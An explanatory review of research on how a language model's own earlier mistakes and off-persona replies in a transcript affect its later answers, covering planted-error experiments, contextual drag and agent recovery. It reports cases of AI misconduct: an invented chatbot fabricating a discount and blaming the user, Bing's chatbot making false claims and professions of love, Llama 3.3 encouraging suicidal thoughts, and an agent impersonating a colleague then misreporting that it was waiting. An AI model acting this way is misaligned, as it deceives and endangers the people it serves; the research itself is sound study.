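# How a language model's own off-persona outputs shape its later behaviour in long dialogues

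## What does it mean for a model to condition on its own earlier behaviour?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. To answer a message, the model takes in the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Any answers that were careless, rude or out of character are therefore part of the text it has to continue. Several experiments suggest that this can make further bad answers more likely. It is less clear how strong the effect is and why it happens.

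In an invented example, a user gives a chatbot three invoices, for 140, 85 and 60 dollars, and asks for the total. The chatbot answers 275, but the correct total is 285. The user doesn't notice, adds a fourth invoice for 40 dollars, and gets the answer 315. When the user asks where that figure comes from, the chatbot says it took a ten-dollar discount off the second invoice, though nobody had mentioned a discount. The user objects, and the chatbot replies that the discount is in the user's own first message and suggests reading more carefully.

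So one slip in addition has turned, within four answers, into a false accusation. The mechanics behind this are simple. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The picking is usually partly random, so the same model might have written 285 on ninety-five tries out of a hundred. But the transcript stores only the answer that came up. The user's next message goes underneath it, and the whole transcript becomes the input for the next answer. With *u* for the user's turns and *a* for the assistant's, the fourth answer is a draw from

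p(a₄ | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃, a₃, u₄)

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are things the model itself wrote. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout the chat. Whatever the first answer does to the fourth, it does through the text.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that by default the service keeps nothing between requests. The developer's program sends the full conversation every time, so Claude's earlier replies are literally part of the input for its next one. The guide adds that developers can write these earlier replies themselves. They could once also write the beginning of Claude's next answer, called a prefill, which Claude then continued. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject prefills but still accept invented earlier turns. Most experiments on this subject depend on being able to put words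 in the model's mouth in this way.

In the invoice dialogue, the 315 comes from adding correctly to a wrong total, so it needs no special explanation. The made-up discount and the accusation are new faults that do not follow arithmetically from the wrong total. A careful experiment has to separate inherited errors from new ones.

A model's context is all the text it takes in before it produces its next words. Developers train a base model only to predict the next piece of text in books, code, web forums and so on. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author, because it has to represent the habits and aims of a forum user or a politician to predict what that person will say next. The paper calls each such character a persona. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce helpful,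 accurate answers. The resulting character is the assistant persona. On this account, a chat model is still continuing a transcript, and post-training has mainly changed which character speaks in the assistant's turns.

A model can also pick up a task or pattern from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 that relied on it. Developers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and a base model would then act as a rudimentary assistant. This suggests that bad examples might partly undo the assistant behaviour. That is a mild concern in long chats, where the assistant's own earlier turns come before the user's latest message, just as the samples came before the question.

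### What counts as off-persona

An off-persona output is a turn that the assistant persona would not normally produce. The term covers some rather different things.

Careless errors are the mildest off-persona outputs. The model in the invoice example can add three small numbers, so its total of 275 is out of character for a competent assistant. A wrong answer to a problem beyond the model's ability is in character, because the assistant persona would get it wrong too.

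Lapses in conduct include inventing the discount, blaming the user for it, flattering the user, and giving dangerous help that the model would ordinarily refuse.

Some off-persona output is role-play that the user requested. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and graded whether each answer took on the role fully, partly or not at all. A model that speaks as a ghost on request is correctly following instructions. The role-play becomes a problem if the model still speaks as a ghost when the user moves on to a tax question, or if the role leads to conduct the user never asked for. Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for this kind of slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is untypical of the model.

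The distinction matters because evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another. An experiment in which wrong sums lead to more wrong sums is not evidence that rudeness leads to more rudeness, and neither finding would show how a pirate voice affects a model's honesty.

### Separating the causes

Long chats often go worse than short ones. That alone is weak evidence for the feedback loop, because at least two other things could cause it.

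Length alone can hurt a model's performance, even with no bad behaviour anywhere in the context. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted padding between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With 30,000 tokens of text in all, most of it irrelevant essays, Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2%. Even 7,500 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's score on school mathematics by about seven points. These models date from 2024, and the harm was uneven (Gemini's mathematics score went up).

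The user's messages may also cause a model to drift from its persona. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models close to the assistant persona, while emotionally vulnerable users, and users who pressed the models to reflect on their own workings, tended to draw them away from it. In one test conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. In a chat like that, the user's distress, the model's own earlier answers and the amount of text all build up together, so observation alone can't show which of them caused the harmful response.

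Self-conditioning is the claim that a model's own earlier turns cause some of the change in its behaviour over a long dialogue. To test this, we keep the user messages and the length the same, change only the assistant's earlier turns from a₁, a₂, a₃ to a₁′, a₂′, a₃′, and have the model answer again. The altered transcript is called an edited history. If the model's answers shift systematically, the earlier turns caused the shift, since nothing else differed. The name "self-conditioning" comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They planted wrong answers in a model's record of a long task and found that its later accuracy fell.

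Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, come closest to carrying out this design in full. They ran five models through 627 tasks in which a simulated user revealed the instructions piece by piece. They then replayed the conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced every assistant turn before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether the shorter transcript explained the gain, they also tested a subset of 264 conversations with the placeholder repeated until it matched the original turns in length. Scores on this subset rose by .069 with the short placeholder and .068 with the long one, so restoring the length did not undo the gain.

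The average combines very different results. Blanking the history raised scores by .223 on tasks where the model had to issue commands to other software, but lowered them by .133 on programming tasks. One of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse without its earlier turns. On tasks with a pass-or-fail result, the edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since reruns of the same edit did not always give the same result. Still, a model's earlier turns often contain useful work that a good assistant should build on, such as half-finished code, so self-conditioning is a defect only when those turns are bad.

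Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied logs of real chats. An AI grader flagged 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2, about 14%, for "context pollution", the paper's term for an error, a false fact or a habit that carries over from an earlier assistant turn. In one example, a user asks for code that uses a method called UMAP and later asks for t-SNE, another method, instead. The model reuses a setting from the UMAP code, which leaves a bug in the new program.

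Huang and colleagues then took the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories, replaced every earlier assistant turn with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The grader found no pollution in any of the 96 new answers. The count was bound to fall steeply, because an answer can hardly carry over code from a turn that no longer contains it. The grader looked for carried-over faults, so its result doesn't show whether the new answers were better overall. The test does make the length of the history an unlikely cause of these particular faults. The original history came from the logs, so GPT-5.2 was often continuing answers that another model had written.

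Li and colleagues acknowledge that edited histories are limited because a real user might have replied differently. If the chatbot in the invoice example had answered 285, the user would have had no strange figure to ask about and no invented discount to dispute. Keeping the user's messages fixed isolates the direct effect of the model's earlier words on its later ones. It excludes cases where a bad answer provokes a message that leads to a worse answer, as well as cases where the user spots the mistake and corrects it. The total effect in a live conversation could therefore be larger or smaller.

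### Exposure bias and the Bing chatbot

This worry predates chatbots. In 2015 most text generators were recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one word at a time. Researchers trained them by supplying the correct previous word at every step, but in use the network gets its own last guess instead. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) pointed out that an early mistake can then grow quickly, because it puts the network in a situation it never encountered in training.

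One way to help a network cope with its own mistakes is to train it partly on its own guesses. In one experiment, researchers randomly chose, for each word during training, whether to give the network the true previous word or its own guess, and they used its guesses more often as training went on. This raised its score on an image captioning test from 89.5 to 92.1. A network that had to rely on its own guesses throughout training scored only 49.7. A version that received random words in place of its own guesses scored 90.9, which suggests that around half of the benefit came from practice with wrong input of any kind.

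A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the problem exposure bias, meaning that the model is trained on correct text and never on its own output. They turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole sequences itself and training rewards the good ones. Sinha and colleagues treat exposure bias as a word-level problem similar to self-conditioning. The two are similar, but they can have different causes. In exposure bias, the model does badly because its training text never contained errors like the ones it has made. A chat model might do badly for nearly the opposite reason, because its training text is full of careless speakers who go on being careless, which makes more carelessness a good prediction.

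The public saw this problem, or something like it, in February 2023, when Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the episode, reports that the chatbot told a reporter at The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams, and told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he and his spouse did not love each other. Roose wrote that the exchange had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep, according to GeekWire.

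Microsoft offered an explanation within days in *The new Bing & Edge*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. The company suspected that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft did not mention the chatbot's own earlier replies, although they are another obvious possible cause, because a model that has just declared its love is continuing a transcript in which the assistant is in love.

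In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session, after which the user had to start again with an empty context. It soon raised the limit to six. Such a limit shortens the transcript, gives the user less room to provoke the chatbot, and discards what the chatbot has said, so it could have worked equally well whichever of the three was the cause.

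## Do a model's own mistakes make its next mistake more likely?

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if no mistake has any effect on the next. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs an error. Its chance of getting through *t* steps without a mistake is then pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length *H* as the number of steps at which this chance falls to some chosen level *s*. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives

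H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of a run with no mistakes (s = 0.5), a step accuracy of 90% gives a horizon of 7 steps, 99% gives 69, and 99.9% gives 693. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up on a short test, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

This formula has no feedback loop. A model with a step accuracy of 99% will make at least one mistake in most 200-step tasks, yet it may be as reliable at step 200 as at step 1. So a high failure rate on long tasks is not evidence that mistakes cause more mistakes. To show that they do, researchers need to find that single-step accuracy falls during the task and that earlier mistakes caused the fall.

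Real tasks don't follow the formula very closely. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which models carry out long chains of operations on other software, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments it attempted separately. If success on each segment were independent, it would have completed about 35% of the twenty-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the grading skipped some intermediate checks in the chains. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law.

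### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that a model could fail only by making mistakes in carrying it out. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers for the words it was sent. In the simplest version, each user message contains one word, and the model replies with only the new total. The instructions include a few worked examples.

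The sample prompt in the paper gives "alarm" the value 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. If the user sends these words one at a time, the correct answers are 88, then 88 − 31 = 57, then 57 − 64 = −7. The table also shows a model that makes a mistake on the second turn and writes 67.

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Total after a slip on turn 2 | Is the step right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
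| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | no |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | yes |

The third total is wrong, but the third step is right, because 67 − 64 is 3. The study's main measure, turn accuracy, depends only on whether the model changed its previous total by the correct amount, so this example counts as one mistake, not two. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means that the model is making new mistakes, unlike the second wrong total in the invoice example, which followed arithmetically from the first.

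The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet after 15 turns, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were free of mistakes. By the formula, that corresponds to an average step accuracy of at most about 95.5%. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers, but their accuracy fell when they also had to carry a total forward.

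Self-conditioning on errors can't explain why the perfect runs ended so early, because a perfect run ends at its first mistake, when the history contains no earlier ones. Self-conditioning can only affect the steps after that. Turn accuracy, which includes those later steps, also fell as the runs got longer. The growing context, the wrong answers accumulating in it, or both could have caused this decline.

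### Planting wrong answers

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues filled the model's earlier turns with artificial answers in the required format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history contained no errors, so length caused some of the drop. Accuracy at that turn fell further as the researchers planted more errors in a history of the same length.

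Larger models handled length much better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the planted error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues conclude in the main text that size doesn't fix self-conditioning, and in a figure caption they write that size increases it. As a possible explanation, they suggest that larger models may be better at in-context learning in general, which would include learning from bad examples.

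The result was different for thinking models, which developers train to write out reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all of them were right. The paper gives two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results, so it may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may approach each new turn more independently.

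The researchers read the reasoning and saw that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Presumably they added up the words again from the beginning, so an earlier wrong total would have had little effect. This protection would be limited, since many tasks don't allow a fresh start at every turn. Other researchers have also reported that failed attempts in the context can mislead reasoning models too, an effect they call contextual drag.

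Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working still got worse as the error rate in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the experiment is harder to interpret. If they change only the final answer in an old turn, it contradicts the working above it. If they also invent faulty working, they must choose whether the model looked up the wrong number or added wrongly, and each choice might have its own effect.

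### Careless, confused or copying?

The edited histories are good evidence that wrong numbers in the assistant's turns cause new mistakes. It is less obvious how they do it.

Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a change of personality over a conversation, in this case "toward a personality that makes errors". On this reading, the model treats the transcript as the work of a careless bookkeeper and predicts more carelessness. But mistakes could also become more likely without anything we would normally call a change of character. Wrong totals in the history are also bad examples, and a hundred of them might outweigh the few good examples in the instructions. Or the model might be unsure which number to add to, because the last total doesn't match the words before it.

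Turn accuracy can also count a correction as a mistake. Suppose the model in the table corrects its slip by answering −7 on turn 3. The total is now right, but the change from 67 to −7 is −74 instead of the correct −64, so the turn counts as wrong. In practice this probably matters little for the models without thinking, because they could add up at most a few words in one answer and so had no realistic way to recompute a hundred turns.

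If wrong answers made a model more error-prone in general, mistakes on one task should also increase its mistakes on another. An experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) comes close to testing this. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. The counter and the sum appeared on the same line, but neither depended on the other.

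When the ledger contained only records, the counter never went wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs on each of two machines. On one machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong counter. Even with so many wrong numbers in its history, the model got the code or the sum wrong on only 0.58% of the relevant steps, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. These results give no sign that the model became more error-prone overall, though the data from the second machine are also compatible with a rise of about 60% in code and sum errors.

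A separate experiment gives a reason for caution about this result. Serval changed the counter in a single answer to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. Measured by turn accuracy, this is just one mistake, because every later step correctly added one. The thousands of wrong counters in the other experiment may therefore mostly reflect correct counting from a wrong starting point. Such a history would give a model little evidence that its author was careless.

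Serval also checked whether errors could increase when the model had made none before. The model also had to flag records it had seen earlier. In steps with no previous errors of any kind, Serval found 3 flagging mistakes in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. These counts are very small, and Serval chose this check after seeing the data. They do fit the result Sinha and colleagues found with flawless histories, where some of the decline was unrelated to previous mistakes.

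A model may also be copying its earlier answers, which seems to explain much of what happens when a user repeats a question. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question several times, planted the same wrong answer in each of its earlier turns, and then asked again. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes, and accuracy dropped by 37% on average. Planted mistakes can therefore lower the accuracy of much more capable models than the ones in the running-sum test, including one from 2026.

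Nam and colleagues then examined the wrong answers that seven smaller open models gave to difficult science questions with four options each. After two planted mistakes, between 45% and 87% of a model's wrong answers were the planted one. After ten, the range was 75% to 99%. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick the planted one a third of the time. These models were mostly repeating a particular mistake, which is a problem for a user who wants a second opinion. The results are much weaker evidence that the models would have done worse on a new question. The running sum is a better test of that, because each turn adds a new word.

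### Mistakes the model made itself

Someone else wrote all these planted mistakes, so they may differ from a model's own. A random wrong total might look out of place, though whether models notice such insertions is a separate question. A model's own mistake is something it was inclined to write, so it could be more persuasive to the model. In a related finding, models that Nam and colleagues trained on conversations with planted errors became better at ignoring such errors, but not necessarily at correcting their own answers over several attempts.

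An earlier paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), describes a similar problem within single answers, which it calls hallucination snowballing. The researchers collected questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and justified it with at least one false claim. For example, a model might deny that 97 is prime and then explain that 97 is 7 times 13. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. So the models often had the knowledge to reject the false explanation, but gave it because they had already committed to an answer.

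The false explanation in this example supports the wrong answer. Making a second error to support the first is a narrower effect than becoming more error-prone. A model that gives one false date in a long biography does not need another false date to support it.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the factual claims in long answers of that kind one at a time. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. After a false or unsupported claim, the next one was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the larger one, which works out to about 80% and 50%. The larger model is more accurate in both cases, but a false claim makes more difference to what it writes next. The paper's title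 could easily mislead, because the overall share of supported claims on one of its tests rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest.

All such observations are ambiguous, because mistakes also cluster when they don't influence each other. For example, an agent (a model that acts by using software tools) might take half its steps in easy files, where 2% are wrong, and half in hard files, where 30% are wrong. Even if one mistake doesn't affect the next, a step that follows a mistake will be wrong 28% of the time, and a step that follows a correct one only 14% of the time, because most mistakes happen in hard files.

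Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. This excludes answers on topics where the model knew everything or nothing, but it doesn't account for differences within an answer, such as between a politician's well-documented career and obscure childhood.

Chakrabarti also intervened by having a stronger model monitor the weaker one after a false claim and steer it away from some of its riskier word choices until the next claim began. This prevented 21–60% of the false claims that would have followed, but the stronger model's guidance might also have prevented some false claims after a true one.

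Agents' mistakes also cluster on longer tasks, and the cause is again uncertain. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite figures for an agent that used GPT-4 to edit code. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after an edit had failed. The failed edit might have made further failures more likely, or the code might just have been hard to edit.

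*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses data from 22 models that each tried 108 tasks three times. It focuses on 515 cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. When a model called a tool not on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too.

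Wang and colleagues count this study, along with the edited histories of Sinha and colleagues, as support for a causal claim. The 22.7-point figure seems to be weaker evidence than that. Holding the model and the task fixed rules out some explanations, but an unusual tool choice isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that opens a spreadsheet where most others used a database will probably make several spreadsheet calls in a row, which would produce the same pattern even if its plan were sound.

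Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in tasks other than the running sum. They searched failed runs that other researchers had annotated for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. They estimated that this happened in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results, but an agent with no idea how to find the product would have kept searching even if it couldn't see its earlier attempts. The estimates also depend on judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, and they come only from runs that had already failed.

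### Recovering from a mistake

The damage from a mistake depends a good deal on whether the model can correct it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation using invented numbers. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If runs never recover from errors, about 10% survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive, even though the rate of new errors is the same.

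Checking their own work gave models little lasting help in tests by Sinha and colleagues, who told them to verify the previous total at every turn, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next word. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the long checks filled their context sooner, and they then did much worse. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

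Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns worked better. It kept an accurate total for longer, and a smaller window helped more. A smaller window removes old mistakes but also shortens the context, so we can't tell from this result alone which of the two was responsible. The result also depends on the task, because the model needs only the last total and the new word to work out the next total. A small window would cause problems in work that relies on older messages, such as programming.

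Keeping the history and correcting the mistakes in it fully repairs the running sum, because the total exists only in the transcript. An agent's mistakes can also exist elsewhere, such as a wrong booking or a damaged file, and correcting the transcript doesn't fix those.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the record of an agent's mistake affects its next steps. In the main experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the history unchanged, the new models got 50% of the next few slots right. This fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in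 the grid. It rose to 66% when they left the mistake visible and added a truthful note with the correct value, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content.

Only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost came from the wrong slot, which the new models may have left alone because the history marked it as finished. The other 4.1 came from the other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part. The models were also continuing a run they had not started, so this was not strictly a test of how they respond to their own mistakes.

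The result is still some evidence against a simple version of the self-conditioning account. If merely having a mistake in the context seriously harmed these models' performance, hiding it should have helped. Any benefit was too small to outweigh the harm from a false record. An agent can also use a visible mistake to see what still needs fixing.

Some agents seem to use information from their earlier errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent had recovered from one error and later made another. The agent recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. It may have reused a fix that was still in its context. However, some types of error may be easy to fix every time, which would produce a similar difference without any learning.

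Very small models can react in the opposite way. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model, chose among several possible actions in a code-repair task. The probability it assigned to one call rose from 9% to 86% after it saw that call fail. When it instead generated its next action freely, always taking the most likely token, it repeated the failed call exactly in only 10% of cases, up from none. The error message was a reason to try something else, but the failed call was now in the model's context, where the model could copy it.

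Larger agents also overlook evidence of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run from another collection, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different person, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

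## Does reasoning before answering remove the effect?

In the running-sum experiment, thinking models were as accurate after a hundred wrong answers as after a hundred right ones. A few months later, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning models do worse on a problem when their context contains a failed attempt at it. Both results can be true because the experiments differ in several important ways.

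### Failed drafts in the prompt

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems: four from mathematics competitions, two of exam questions, one about computer code, and an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24. To save money, they ran the three proprietary models only on the competition problems. Each model attempted the problems with nothing else in its context, and then again with one or two wrong solutions added.

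The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on each set, so a model sometimes saw its own work and sometimes another model's. The researchers deleted the hidden reasoning and put only the written solution in the user's message as a "draft", so nothing marked it as the model's own earlier turn. In the standard prompt, they asked the model to check the draft step by step, give a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas, but they did not reveal that the draft was wrong.

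These are the results, in percent, on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

Cheng and colleagues put the typical drop at 10–20%, but some drops were much larger. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, a single wrong draft lowered every open model's score by 23 to 36 points. With two wrong drafts, Nemotron-32B got only 20% right, which is worse than guessing among four options. The researchers kept only problems that the source models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the drops would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems.

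The evidence for the strongest models is limited. Averaged over the four competitions, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by about three points and Gemini 3 Pro's by just under two. These averages cover 60 problems, which each model tried 16 times. On one competition, GPT-5 scored slightly higher with the draft. On another, the paper reports identical scores for Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in all three conditions, which looks like a copying error.

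### When the model knows the draft is wrong

The models may simply have failed to spot the mistake and adopted the draft, as the prompt allowed. To test this, Cheng and colleagues repeatedly told the models in the prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that they must not copy it. The warning reduced Nemotron-32B's average loss on the competitions from 14 points to 5, but roughly doubled GPT-OSS-120B's, from 14 to 29. On MMLU, five of the six models tested did better with a draft marked as wrong than with no draft, perhaps because ruling out one of four options makes a question easier.

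The researchers also looked at the answers under the standard prompt in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. On the 2025 tournament problems, GPT-OSS-20B still got only 34% of these right, compared with 57% without a draft. Nemotron-7B's score rose from 63% to 72%. A model probably spots mistakes more often in problems it finds easy, which would inflate both models' scores with a draft. So the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is more informative than the gain in Nemotron-7B.

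GPT-OSS-20B, the worst-affected model, also seems to have had trouble checking the draft. It lost an average of 33 points across the competitions with the standard prompt, but only 11 when the researchers removed the instruction to check the draft. But removing the instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU from 41% to 24%.

### Inheriting the structure of a mistake

The Game of 24 gives a more direct view of how a draft affects a new solution. The player gets four whole numbers and must combine them into 24 with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and a failed draft proposes

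(7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 32

A correct solution is

(7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 24

We can draw each expression as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. Each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation. In this invented example the distance is 1, because only the plus sign has to change.

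Cheng and colleagues found that models' solutions were closer to the draft when it was in context than when it was not. As the example shows, a close solution can be right, and Cheng and colleagues warn that distance from the draft does not measure performance. But accuracy on the puzzle also fell, from 78% to 43% for Qwen3-32B with one wrong draft in context, and to 25% with two.

Some of this closeness must come from models accepting the draft, but that can't explain all of it, because the solutions also stayed closer when the prompt said the draft was wrong, and generally when the model had concluded this itself. Removing the permission to reuse sound ideas made little difference. A model can apparently reject an answer and still follow much of the reasoning that led to it.

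### Repeated refinement and attempted repairs

Many systems have a model improve its answer over several rounds. Cheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B. The model first answered with an empty context, and each new answer then became the draft for the next round. Accuracy gradually declined, while taking the most common answer among independent attempts steadily improved it. This part of the study is the closest to self-conditioning because every draft was the model's own. But the paper shows the decline for only one model, which was chosen because wrong drafts affected it so badly.

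Cleaning the context helped more often than not. In one method, the model revised the draft before solving the problem. In another, it wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, kept only the steps of the draft that fitted the strategy, and then solved the problem. With this filtering, Nemotron-32B scored 92% on the 2025 tournament problems, above its 80% with no draft. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, filtering restored Qwen3-32B's score from 34% to 58%, while revision lowered it further, to 27%. Neither method restored every model's score on every task. Both use extra computation, so some of the gains may come from the additional attempts at the problem.

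The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples of how to handle a draft. Examples with a correct draft reused its answer, while those with a wrong draft started again with reasoning that the model had produced without any draft. After training, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one competition, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three. On all four, it remained below the model's accuracy without a draft. Accuracy with a correct draft fell by 22 to 28 points, which on three of the four competitions was far more than the gain with a wrong draft.

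### A wrong answer in the assistant's turn

In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a mistake in an assistant turn, where a chat model's own mistakes would normally be. They showed Qwen3-8B a complete mathematics problem, followed by an invented assistant turn that claimed to have solved it. That turn gave an incorrect answer, usually one more than the right one, and attributed it to a "checked calculation". The user then asked for the final answer.

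Across 103 problems, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when Lin and colleagues put a wrong number in the model's own turn. It fell to 63.1% when they instead put the number in the user's message, as a hint from a "verified calculation". They caution that the two versions differ in wording and layout, so the gap doesn't show that the model relies more on its own turns than on the user's. A bare request for the final answer may also have sounded like a request to repeat the wrong number.

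The main purpose of the study was to train models to rely less on their premature guesses. When a user reveals a problem piece by piece, a model often guesses before it has all the facts, and the guesses stay in the transcript. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the problems when given them whole but only 65.9% when given them in pieces. Replacing its earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length raised the lower score to 80.6%, so the replies themselves caused much of the loss.

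For the training, the researchers used a frozen copy of the same model as a teacher. The student, the copy in training, wrote a final answer *y* after the piecemeal conversation *h*. The teacher saw only the complete problem *c* and assigned probabilities to each next token of the student's answer. Training then minimised the average, over the tokens of the answer, of

D( p_student(· | h, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_teacher(· | c, y₍<t₎) )

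where y₍<t₎ is the answer up to token *t*, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The student therefore learned to answer as if it had seen the problem whole and had never made its guesses.

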